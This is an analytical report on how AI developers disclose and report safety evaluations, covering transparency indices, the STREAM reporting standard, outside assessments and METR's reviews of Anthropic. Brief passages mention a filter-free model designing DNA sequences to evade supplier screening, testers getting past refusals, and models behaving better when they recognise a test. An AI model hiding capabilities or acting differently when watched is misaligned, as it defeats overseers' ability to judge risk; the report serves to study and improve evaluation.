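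About two thirds of the fall in 2025 happened because the team scored a different set of companies. The average for the nine companies scored in both years fell by five or six points, while the overall average fell by 17. The five companies that dropped out had averaged about 63 in 2024, and the four newcomers averaged 21.5.

Even the smaller fall reflects changes in the questions as well as in companies' behaviour. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) said that later editions would adjust the indicators. In 2025 the team kept only nine of them unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and reworked the rest, often making them stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation", but now it must list the capabilities it specifically trained for.

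Two of the nine companies, Anthropic and Mistral, also left the team to compile their reports in 2025. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points and the others 25. Part of this gap exists because companies that are reluctant to write reports disclose less in general. On six indicators that depend on something already public, such as downloadable model weights, companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5. But much of the rest of the gap must come from information that the team could not have found.

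Some companies did disclose less on questions that stayed the same. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, which it had previously given as 1.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Meta published the kinds of behaviour it restricted in Llama 2 but did not do so for Llama 4, which had no technical report. Mistral's fall is harder to interpret because its flagship changed from an open model to a closed one.

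Future editions could measure declines in disclosure more reliably by keeping a fixed core of perhaps 30 indicators and publishing a separate total for them. The team could then update the other indicators and still compare the core totals between years.

### Why the largest companies score in the middle

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, ranked between fourth and ninth of the 13 companies. Wan and colleagues suggest that large firms want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a very high one. They know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose.

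The scores have converged, as this explanation predicts. In 2023 the five companies ranged from 12 (Amazon) to 54 (Meta), and in 2025 from 31 to 46. But Meta's score fell 23 points to 31, which suggests the company wasn't worried about its rank. Shared reasons for secrecy could also produce similar scores. Several developers face copyright lawsuits that discourage them from describing their training data, and many treat their computing as a competitive advantage. Google told the team that exact figures on computing could help competitors work out its methods.

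Selling to businesses may encourage high scores more than the ranking does. The top three companies sell mainly to other businesses, which take on some of the model's risks when they build it into a product. IBM advertises its models partly on trust. But Amazon, which the team puts in the same category, scored only 39, so having business customers does not guarantee a high score.

For safety evaluations, the answers on testing matter more than the totals:

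| What the company disclosed | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Tests of the model's capabilities | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 2 |
| Tests of its risks, run before release and published with it | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Which outside parties it hired to assess risks | 5 |
| How well its safety measures work | 3 |
| How much the test questions overlap with the training data | 0 |

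Capability scores help sell a model, while disclosing its risks may help someone sue the developer. The table is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

### An audit of about 102,000 published results

Outsiders can also examine published results one by one. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a system that gathers results from public databases and leaderboards and shows what information each result is missing. They chose the fields it covers by reviewing 52 papers, and refined the system through interviews with 12 people who produce or use evaluations.

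An evaluation card traces every score through up to five levels: a family of benchmarks, a collection within it, a single benchmark, a part of that benchmark and a scoring rule. For example, a headline might give GPT-5 a score of 0.994 on "MATH". The card shows that this is accuracy on one version, MATH-500, in the Artificial Analysis collection. The card also has four signals, which show whether someone could rerun the test, how fully the benchmark is documented, who reported the result, and whether scores from different sources or settings agree.

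The audit covered 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Its main figures count different things:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 96.5% | Combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric that lack at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test (48,698 of 50,461) |
| 98.2% | Pairs of a model and a benchmark for which only one party reported a result (of 49,865) |
| 51.9% | Groups of scores for the same metric from several organisations that differ by more than 5% (94 of 181) |
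| 10.7% | Share of the 28 documentation fields filled in for the median benchmark |

For an ordinary test, the basic details are the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and the maximum length of its answers. For a test in which the model acts over many steps, the basic details also include a description of the software, the plan and the limits. Every result from a test of this kind lacked a description of the plan and the limits.

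The audit checked database records, so a missing detail may still be documented elsewhere. A company could state the temperature in an appendix to its model report while the database field stays blank. Reuel and colleagues say the gaps are in the public record and not in their system, which is fair for the sources they used. But 96.5% is probably too high an estimate of the share of results that nobody documented at all.

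The same caution applies to the comparison between developers and outsiders. In the 180 pairs for which both had reported a result, outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic details on average, while developers' contained none. Outsiders often use standard testing software that saves settings automatically, which may explain part of the difference.

The 98.2% figure includes results from leaderboards that test thousands of models by themselves, since a leaderboard also counts as one party, so it does not mean that developers graded their own models in nearly every case. Results that came only from the developer made up 15.1% of those for benchmarks of multi-step tasks and 0.8% of those for safety benchmarks. The 0.8% figure is less reassuring than it looks, because most of these results come from public benchmarks, while companies run many of their most important safety tests privately,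 with questions that nobody else has.

When only one organisation reports a score, readers have no way to notice a mistake. When several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of the groups. Some of those differences are probably due to chance, since the audit applied the same 5% threshold to small and large benchmarks. Others are probably due to different settings.

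The median of 10.7%, or three fields out of 28, is the least reliable of the four figures. The system had a matching description for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, and many of the others may have good documentation that it had not collected.

### Arguments for and against ranking

Reuel and colleagues chose not to grade or rank anyone, and let readers see the blanks. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) instead scores companies, on the view that scoring helps make them more open.

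There is some evidence for this. Between 2023 and 2025, Amazon's score rose from 12 to 39 and AI21 Labs' from 25 to 66. An earlier study found that, of 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration to protect their models from theft, 11 had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies described their protections, and Wan and colleagues say that some did so because of the index. They also say that the first edition influenced the transparency rules in the European Union's AI Act and a bill in the US Congress.

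The pressure is clearly limited, though. In a single year, Meta lost about half of its points and Mistral about two thirds. The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined, and one company said its team was too busy.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published the most detailed criticism soon after the first edition. Some of the critics had worked on BLOOM-Z, an open model they thought the index had scored unfairly. They argued that the index measures how well a company documents a product, and that companies would turn the score into a target. A company could hire people to write something about each indicator without changing what it does. They called this "a mostly pay-to-win game" that would favour large, established companies.

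The 2025 results support half of that prediction. Companies gained an average of 9.7 points during the reply period, which shows that effort raises scores, and almost all of IBM's answers copied the format of the team's examples. But the largest companies did not score highest. Writer and AI21 Labs, which are far smaller than Google or Meta, came second and third.

EleutherAI also objected that GPT-4 earned half the points for its methods and basic properties, even though OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing of substance about how it built the model. The index team replied that releasing a model's weights earns points on six indicators. EleutherAI found that GPT-4 had earned points on five of those six without releasing its weights. The 2025 edition partly corrects this serious fault. OpenAI now scores nothing for basic information about its model, and a company that calls an evaluation reproducible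 must publish the code and prompts.

Another complaint was that research projects lost points on questions that made no sense for them, such as how many people use a model that anyone can download. The team now scores only companies, and it gives a company credit for saying it lacks a piece of information and naming who has it. This is fairer, but it means a point does not always stand for a fact readers can use.

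A ranking can instead try to judge safety directly. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a panel of reviewers graded companies on their conduct. The panel gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, with Mistral last. Grading conduct avoids rewarding a company just for filling in answers, but a company can't look up exactly what would have raised its grade, and another panel might weigh the same conduct differently. Reviewers also depend heavily on what companies publish, so a company that hides a bad test result may get a better grade than one that reports it.

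## Writing a reporting standard for safety evaluations

A ranking can credit a company for publishing a safety test, but readers also need enough detail to judge what the result means. Researchers have tried to specify that detail for dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause serious harm, for example by guiding someone through making a biological weapon or by breaking into a computer network.

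Developers use safety evaluation results to decide what safeguards a model needs. Under its policy, OpenAI classes a model as "High" if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the model report for two new versions of GPT-5.6, describes four tests of laboratory knowledge, each with a threshold based on how well human experts did. Both models passed three of the four thresholds, so OpenAI treated them as High and gave them the same safeguards as the earlier versions. It also ran two tests for a more serious level, "Critical", and concluded that neither model had reached it.

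### Why low scores need the most explanation

Developers want high scores on ordinary benchmarks, so they have good reason to look for the prompts, tools and settings that produce them. But on a dangerous-capability test, a low score is reassuring, so poor elicitation makes a developer's model look safer than it is, much as a weak attack makes a defence look stronger.

A model can score low on a test even when it has the ability being tested. It may misread the prompt, refuse to answer, or run on a badly configured server. NAAIMES warns about all three problems in its best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Even an honest team may not look for them if it is pleased with the low score.

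SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests that SecureBio, an outside assessor, ran for OpenAI in 2026. In one task, the model had to design genetic sequences that would get past the screening tools used by DNA suppliers. The version intended for release refused outright. A second version, without the usual filters or the trained habit of refusing, achieved the highest score SecureBio had recorded, although its method would be inconvenient for a criminal to use. A reader who saw only the first result could easily conclude that the model was incapable of the task.

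Dangerous-capability tests are also harder to report than ordinary ones. Many are private, so readers can't look up the questions. Some details would help an attacker, such as a full question about modifying a virus or an account of how the testers got past the model's refusals. If developers followed a standard copied from research papers, they would publish details they should keep secret.

### The six parts of STREAM

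*STREAM (ChemBio)*, published in August 2025, is a standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Eight researchers wrote it, starting from a checklist one of them had made for earlier reports. They revised it after comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Each of its 28 criteria has a minimum requirement and a fuller one. A model report gets half a point for meeting the minimum and a full point for also giving all or most of the rest. The information has to be in the model report, even if it is already in the paper that introduced the benchmark.

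The criteria fall into six groups. Under threat relevance, developers must state which scores would show that a model has or lacks the capability, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. McCaslin and colleagues give the invented example of a multiple-choice test on which science undergraduates average 60%. The test is much easier than helping in a real laboratory, so a model that scores below 60% probably can't give expert help there, but a higher score doesn't show that it can. If developers don't explain this, readers might mistake a high score on an easy test for proof that the model is dangerous.

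Under the group on test construction and grading, developers who use another AI model to mark answers must say whether anyone compared its marks with those of human experts and, if so, how well the two agreed. An answer key that rejects correct answers for using different units will lower the score and make the tested model seem to know less than it does.

One requirement for elicitation is to state which safeguards were on, how the testers tried to get around them, and how much refusals affected the result. Otherwise, readers could mistake refusal for inability. For one 60-question test in the August 2026 report, OpenAI gives both the usual score and a score that counts every refusal as a success. If a model got 40 questions right and refused another ten, its scores would be 67% and 83%. The higher score is the most the model could have got if it had answered the questions it refused, although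 poor prompts could still have hidden more ability.

The performance criteria require the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty, and the most relevant summary scores, which McCaslin and colleagues expect will usually be the mean and the maximum. In their example, a model averages 47.3% but reaches 68.8% in its best run. The average alone would suggest that the model never gives expert-level answers, although it sometimes does.

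Baselines are the scores, usually from human experts, that readers compare the model's scores with. Developers must say how many people took the test, what their qualifications were, how they were recruited, and what time and tools they had. Without these details, "better than experts" could mean better than a few biologists who were short of time and working outside their specialism. OpenAI set the thresholds for two of its tests at the 80th percentile of scientists' scores, using 19 scientists for one test and 12 for the other, so each threshold depends on the scores of a handful of people. Readers can see this weakness because OpenAI published the group sizes.

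The last group, interpretation, requires developers to say what results would have changed their conclusion. If they don't, readers may assume that the conclusion depended on the tests, when the developer might have reached it whatever the scores. Developers must also report any serious disagreements about the results, and how long their staff had to consider the results before release.

Like medicine's CONSORT list, STREAM assesses how a test is reported, not how good the test is, so a developer can earn full credit by admitting that nobody checked the automated grader and briefly explaining why. McCaslin and colleagues accept this, and warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe. As with conferences that let authors answer "no" without penalty, developers lose nothing by admitting a weakness, but this approach works only if someone with the right expertise reads what they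 admit.

### Three model reports from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, graded the model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports appeared before STREAM, so the grades reflect reporting practice before the standard, not compliance with it. The researchers chose unusually detailed reports, so the grades also reflect some of the best practice of the time.

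Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic marking, so at most 23 apply to any one test. Of those 23, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report for at least one test, eight of them fully. No report met the other seven, which include giving an example question, full details of elicitation, and the conditions that would have falsified the report's conclusion.

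The figure of 16 combines the best parts of three reports, and the reporting on individual tests was much worse. Anthropic's report fully or partly met at most 11 of 23 applicable criteria for any one test, and Google's at most 5 of 19. OpenAI's met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another. All three reports included a version of the same virology test. Only Google gave confidence intervals for it, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave expert scores, so each company could have improved its report by adding what a competitor had included.

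The grades involve some judgement. All three graders had helped write STREAM, and only one made the first assessment of Google's report. The three discussed every grade and invited the companies to object before publishing.

The virology test shows how much a missing detail can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggests that o3 knew no more virology than o1. But OpenAI had used an easier form of the test, in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends asking the model to pick every correct statement from a list and giving no partial credit. When SecureBio tested both models this way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

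With five statements, a random guess succeeds 20% of the time in the easier form and about 3% in the recommended one. A model that can identify one correct statement but can't reliably judge the others gets full credit in the easier form, so a newer model that can judge them all scores no higher. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier form may have reached their ceiling.

The nine-point gap is probably real, since it is about 2.4 standard errors on a test of about 350 questions, the size of OpenAI's current version. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommendation, which came out after the o3 report. But it could have warned readers that the form it used might hide progress. In the same report, it explained how it had changed another benchmark.

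The second example, from Anthropic's report, is a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons. Without a sample question, readers couldn't tell whether the test required simple facts or detailed plans. The small number of questions also limits how precise any score can be. By the usual standard-error formula, a score near 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about 33% to 67%.

Suppose Anthropic had decided that an ability below 60% would rule out the danger. Even if the model scored 50%, its true ability could easily be above 60%. For the whole interval to lie below 60%, the model would have to get no more than 14 of the 33 questions right, or 42%. If developers must report the number of questions, readers can do this calculation even when the developer has not.

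Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other sources, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. The virology comparison favours the model because the experts took a harder form of the test. Even so, comparing Gemini with experts gives a very different impression from Google's comparison, which showed a modest improvement on last year's model.

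Many developers reported less than these three. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight companies each disclosed about one major model. Five mentioned chemical or biological tests, although Meta gave no methods or results. Five mentioned tests of hacking ability, and only three described tests of whether the model could do AI research by itself. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba described no tests in any of these areas, nor any tests of whether a model might deceive its developers.

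### Model reports in 2026

OpenAI's August 2026 report is better on several points that Reed and colleagues criticised. It uses SecureBio's preferred form of the virology test and gives the average score of 36 human experts (22.1%). It also states how many questions or tasks each biological test contains. Reed and colleagues had suggested that OpenAI share its internal thresholds more openly, and the company now publishes a threshold for each biological test it ran.

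The report also lets readers infer what would have falsified one of its conclusions. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached the Critical level in biology by majority rule over three tests. Two results were below their thresholds, so it skipped the third test. Two scores above the thresholds would have led to a different conclusion. OpenAI does not say whether it registered the thresholds or the rule with anyone beforehand.

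The report's text also contains no example question. OpenAI says it tried various elicitation methods, "including scaffolding and prompting where relevant". Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through many steps. OpenAI's description is too vague for an expert to criticise. Some details may be in the main GPT-5.6 report, but they would not count under STREAM's rule that each report must contain its own evidence.

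None of this shows that STREAM caused the improvements. OpenAI might have changed the virology test because SecureBio had published its recommendation. Other researchers, including Reuel and colleagues, cite STREAM, but no developer seems to have announced that it follows the standard. SecureBio aims to follow guidelines from a different group, the AI Evaluator Forum, even though two of STREAM's eight authors worked at SecureBio. Nobody seems to have published STREAM grades for the model reports of 2026, so the evidence for a trend comes from a single report.

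### Extending the standard to hacking and other risks

McCaslin and colleagues thought STREAM would be relatively straightforward to extend to cybersecurity and to AI systems that improve themselves, but no such version seems to have appeared. Most of STREAM's criteria would carry over, but tests in which a model acts over many steps need additions. NAAIMES leaves such tests out of its guidance because they raise further questions about the reliability of the agent, the scaffolding and the setup of the test environment.

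The number of attempts is one detail that a cyber version would have to cover carefully. OpenAI tests whether its models can break into simulated networks, and gives each model 16 attempts at each scenario. The model passes if it succeeds at least once. If $p$ is its chance of success on a single attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of passing is

$$1-(1-p)^{16}$$

If a model needs only one success in 16 attempts to pass, a model that succeeds on 10% of attempts would pass 81% of the time, and one that succeeds on 4% would pass about half the time. This is a sensible measure for an attacker who can keep trying, but a pass could mean one success or 16. On a scenario that involved getting through a firewall, GPT-5.3 Codex passed, GPT-5.4 Thinking failed, GPT-5.5 Thinking passed and GPT-5.6 Sol failed. Skill may have risen and fallen from one model to the next, but low success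 rates and luck could produce the same pattern. Reporting the number of successes out of 16 would help readers judge which explanation is more likely.

A model may behave better when it recognises a test for deception or other misbehaviour. NAAIMES recommends reporting any case in which the model says it thinks it is being tested, and warns that a model may notice without saying so. None of STREAM's 28 criteria covers this. A standard for misbehaviour tests would need a criterion that does, because a low rate of bad behaviour could reflect the model's caution during the test.

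Reporting standards are also beginning to cover models before release. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* sets out a format for reports on models that companies use internally. It gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities that was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public announcement. A report published at release comes too late to inform anyone about the risks during those weeks.

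### Deciding what would count as danger before the test

Preregistration means recording a study's plan before collecting the data. STREAM gives full credit for a conclusion only if the developer says whether it registered its interpretation in advance, in public or with a credible outside body. In one of its examples, a company tells the British and American AI institutes beforehand that it will raise a model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. If the company later required four, the institutes would know it had changed the rule.

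NAAIMES calls preregistration best practice for AI evaluations. It goes further and asks evaluators to write, review and approve both the experiments and a draft report of the results before they start setting up the model for testing. An evaluator who has already drawn up a results table would find it awkward to leave out a test that went badly.

The main objection is that the science is too new for fixed rules. A developer may weigh many kinds of evidence together, and an unexpected result may matter more than anything it planned to measure. Reed and colleagues accept this, and propose that developers publicly register an indicative set of results that would signal greater risk, while remaining free to revise their interpretation as they learn more. STREAM asks developers to acknowledge any such change openly. This seems a reasonable compromise, because it would let outsiders see when a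 developer had changed its mind without preventing it from doing so for a good reason.

Evaluators also need to set rules for elicitation in advance, because they try many prompts and settings. If they choose the best prompt using the same questions that produce the final score, the score will be too high. NAAIMES suggests using a few questions to explore, 70% to 80% to tune the prompts, and 20% to 30% for the final result. It also recommends that evaluators record the settings they discarded.

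Holding out questions for scoring makes the score on a small private test imprecise. Holding out 20% to 30% of 33 questions, a range NAAIMES describes as a rule of thumb, would leave seven to ten for scoring, and a score near 50% on ten questions has an interval of about 31 points either way. In a dangerous-capability test, a somewhat inflated score may be better than such a wide interval, since inflation makes the model look more dangerous. If the testers accept that inflation, the report should say that they tuned and scored on the same questions.

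### Guidance on running tests and describing assessors

NAAIMES based its document on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, in which NIST, the US government's standards institute, introduces its draft guidance, AI 800-2. NIST published the draft in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. No final version seems to have appeared. The guidance is voluntary and covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* introduces a companion publication, which warns that common ways of analysing benchmarks can rest on unstated assumptions and give inaccurate estimates of uncertainty.

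These documents and STREAM complement each other. The government guidance covers how to run a sound test, which STREAM leaves out. The NAAIMES document excludes the interpretation of results, so a developer could follow it closely and still publish a vague conclusion. STREAM devotes five criteria to interpretation.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist for reporting the context of any kind of audit, including the computing resources and data available to the assessors and whether anyone reviewed their work. This context matters because two assessors could run the same test and describe it equally well, but one might have had much better access to the model. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), adds that evaluators should disclose their relationship with the developer.

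SecureBio's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, states that OpenAI switched off its biological content filters for the assessment and suggested ways to get the best performance out of the model, and that SecureBio kept control of its own methods. Readers need to know all three facts because an assessor who relies on the developer for elicitation advice may miss an ability that the developer also missed.

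### Why developers withhold details

The most serious reason to withhold information is that publishing it could help someone cause harm. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sets out the preliminary thinking of the Forum's member companies, and sorts information into three tiers. Companies would publish the first tier, which includes the main findings and the methods for public benchmarks. They would share the second, which includes full descriptions of possible attacks, only with trusted experts and governments. They would keep the third, which includes specific weaknesses in a model, private.

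The Forum also recommends publishing one example question from each benchmark, with dangerous parts removed if necessary. None of the three reports from spring 2025 did this. The risk of revealing dangerous information is a weak excuse for leaving the examples out, since the companies' own industry body considers a redacted example safe.

STREAM allows attestation for details that really are dangerous to publish. The developer gives the full information to an independent body, such as a government AI institute. That body examines it and writes a statement, for example that the elicitation followed good practice, which the developer includes in its model report. STREAM then gives credit as if the developer had published the details. Readers still can't check the work, so an attestation is only as reliable as the body that makes it. Because "we shared our methods with a partner" could mean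 only a brief phone call, the attestation should at least include what the assessors saw and what they concluded.

Opinions differ most on elicitation. Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted developers to publish their elicitation methods, but too few agreed for the Forum to put these in the public tier. A technique that makes a model better at a dangerous task may help criminals and may also be commercially valuable. The Forum suggests that developers could still publish general facts, such as how many hours they spent on elicitation and whether the model had tools. Readers could use those facts to spot a careless effort, but not to confirm that a long one was done well.

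Some experts argue for more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. Such a claim reassures the public, so outsiders have more reason to check it, and a model that can't do the task should be less useful to an attacker. This is a good argument for publishing methods alongside a low score, but a weaker one for publishing the test questions, which may be dangerous whatever the model scores, or elicitation methods that would also work on a stronger model.

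Developers also worry about contamination, a form of data leakage in which published questions enter the training data of later models. ISED recommends holding back a large proportion of the questions for this reason, and describing how the evaluators built and checked the test. Reed and colleagues reply that publishing a single example poses much less risk than publishing the whole set. Unlike on an ordinary benchmark, an inflated score here makes a model look more dangerous, so contamination would usually cause a false alarm.

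The last reason is time, since developers often prepare model reports on tight commercial schedules while several teams and outside assessors are still finishing their work. McCaslin and colleagues say that many of the criteria take only a few sentences, and details shared by several tests need to appear only once. They supply a three-page fill-in-the-blank template and think a clear list might even save time, but nobody seems to have measured this. *EvalCards* (2025), a separate proposal for reporting evaluations, calls for studies that measure both the effort of writing such reports and how well readers understand them.

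Lack of time is a better excuse for leaving out some items than others. Developers who have run a test already know how many questions it had, which version of the model they tested and which safeguards were on. Recruiting experts for a baseline or checking an automatic marker can take weeks, but STREAM does not require developers to do either. They can say that they didn't and explain why. If they have no human baseline, they must also give readers another way to interpret the score, such as thresholds suggested by a panel of experts.

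## Having safety reports checked by outsiders and required by law

Even with a better template, developers still run most of their own safety tests and write the reports. By 2026 some developers were letting outsiders check this work, and the European Union and several American states had passed laws on what the largest developers must disclose.

### Testing, reviewing and auditing

"Third-party assessment" can mean three jobs that need different things from the developer:

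| Job | Question it answers | Access it needs | Independence it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the model | What can the model do? | The model with its safeguards off, and enough time and computing | Control of the methods, and freedom to publish |
| Reviewing the developer's report | Does the evidence support the conclusion? | The unredacted report, the data behind it and staff who can explain it | Freedom to disagree in public and to say what the company removed |
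| Auditing procedures | Did the company do what it promised, or what the law requires? | Records of decisions, system logs and interviews | No financial stake, and criteria that the company did not write |

A company that arranges any one of these can truthfully announce that it had an outside assessment. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI, but its tests could not show whether OpenAI's managers acted on the results. An auditor who looks only at procedures might certify that a company ran a test on schedule even if the test was useless.

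The companies' own Frontier Model Forum expects outside assessments to confirm safety claims, add independent methods and supply extra expertise. A specialist who only fills a gap in the developer's knowledge can work much like a consultant, but someone who confirms the developer's claims can't, because readers need to know that the assessor could have rejected them.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside assessors, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for an assessor's access, independence and openness about how the assessment was done. The standard does not guarantee a good test, since an assessor with excellent access could still choose the wrong questions.

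*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious scheme. Auditors would use confidential information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to judge its practices against outside standards. They would examine the whole company, including models that only its staff use. The scheme has four levels of assurance. At level 1, which Brundage and colleagues consider the peak of current practice, auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. At level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so for now a company could receive a favourable audit while hiding something important.

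They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and a separate body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Some of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have experience of auditing but also stand to benefit from more of it.

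How to pay outside assessors is an unsolved problem. An assessor paid by the developer may hesitate to criticise it, while donations are unpredictable and too small for the amount of work. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* suggests a common fund that developers would pay into.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready for auditing. Financial auditors check standardised statements by settled methods, but AI companies do not make standardised claims about risk, and there is no agreed way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra argues that companies should first publish more of their evidence, so that researchers can work out what a good standard would be. This is a strong argument against audits that end in a simple pass, but a weaker one against using reviewers who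 explain their reasoning, since they can find mistakes before the science is settled.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, publishes its own findings. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found that the report's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

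METR expected Anthropic to correct the public report, so it published one review of the original report and another of the expected revision, and recommended the first review to readers. Other assessors could do the same, because a review of the corrected report alone would have hidden the fault. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the reviewers did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave its internal evidence out of the report.

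Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of Anthropic's next report, from August, with less information. They explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they saw only the internal version of the report, and that Anthropic could redact or veto their review. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Still, if companies can veto reviews, the public can't tell how many unfavourable ones were never published.

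By then METR also had better access to Anthropic. In October, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team worked there from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time employees' hours. Its members interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing, headcount and AI use.

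METR's access was more limited than "like an employee's" suggests. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try unreleased models. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

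METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also disclosed that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions, so an assessor that takes no money from a developer can still depend on its goodwill.

### Had progress doubled?

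METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Not everyone on the team agreed, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence was an index that combines scores from many benchmarks:

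| Analysis | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The interval in the top row covers only uncertainty in each model's score, so the range below it is wider. Most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. METR also guessed, with much uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

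The exact multiple matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation by AI is a plausible cause.

In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic said there that the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

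The public wording may have been an honest summary of the central estimate, but it left out the uncertainty. A gap of 0.03 is almost no evidence of which side of the line the company was on, given how much METR's own later estimates varied with the method. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

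METR's estimate of "about twice" does not establish whether Anthropic passed the threshold either. It compares recent progress with a period that may have been unusually slow for Anthropic, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate. It also covers tasks with clear answers, while the policy covers capabilities overall. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, took the estimate to show that Anthropic had passed the threshold.

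Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that the size of the speed-up was hard to determine. Anthropic had told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones, so it did not concede that its August report was wrong.

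### What METR could not publish

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

The company's reason for removing material is plausible, since a method that speeds up AI research would help competitors and might make the race between them more dangerous. But the reason is also convenient for the company, which alone decided what to remove. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, still considers the main finding significant. As METR said, readers have to take much of it on trust.

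METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The missing evidence included intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. A reporting standard could require a similar table whenever a company redacts an outsider's report. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the unredacted report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, who could judge whether the redactions were reasonable.

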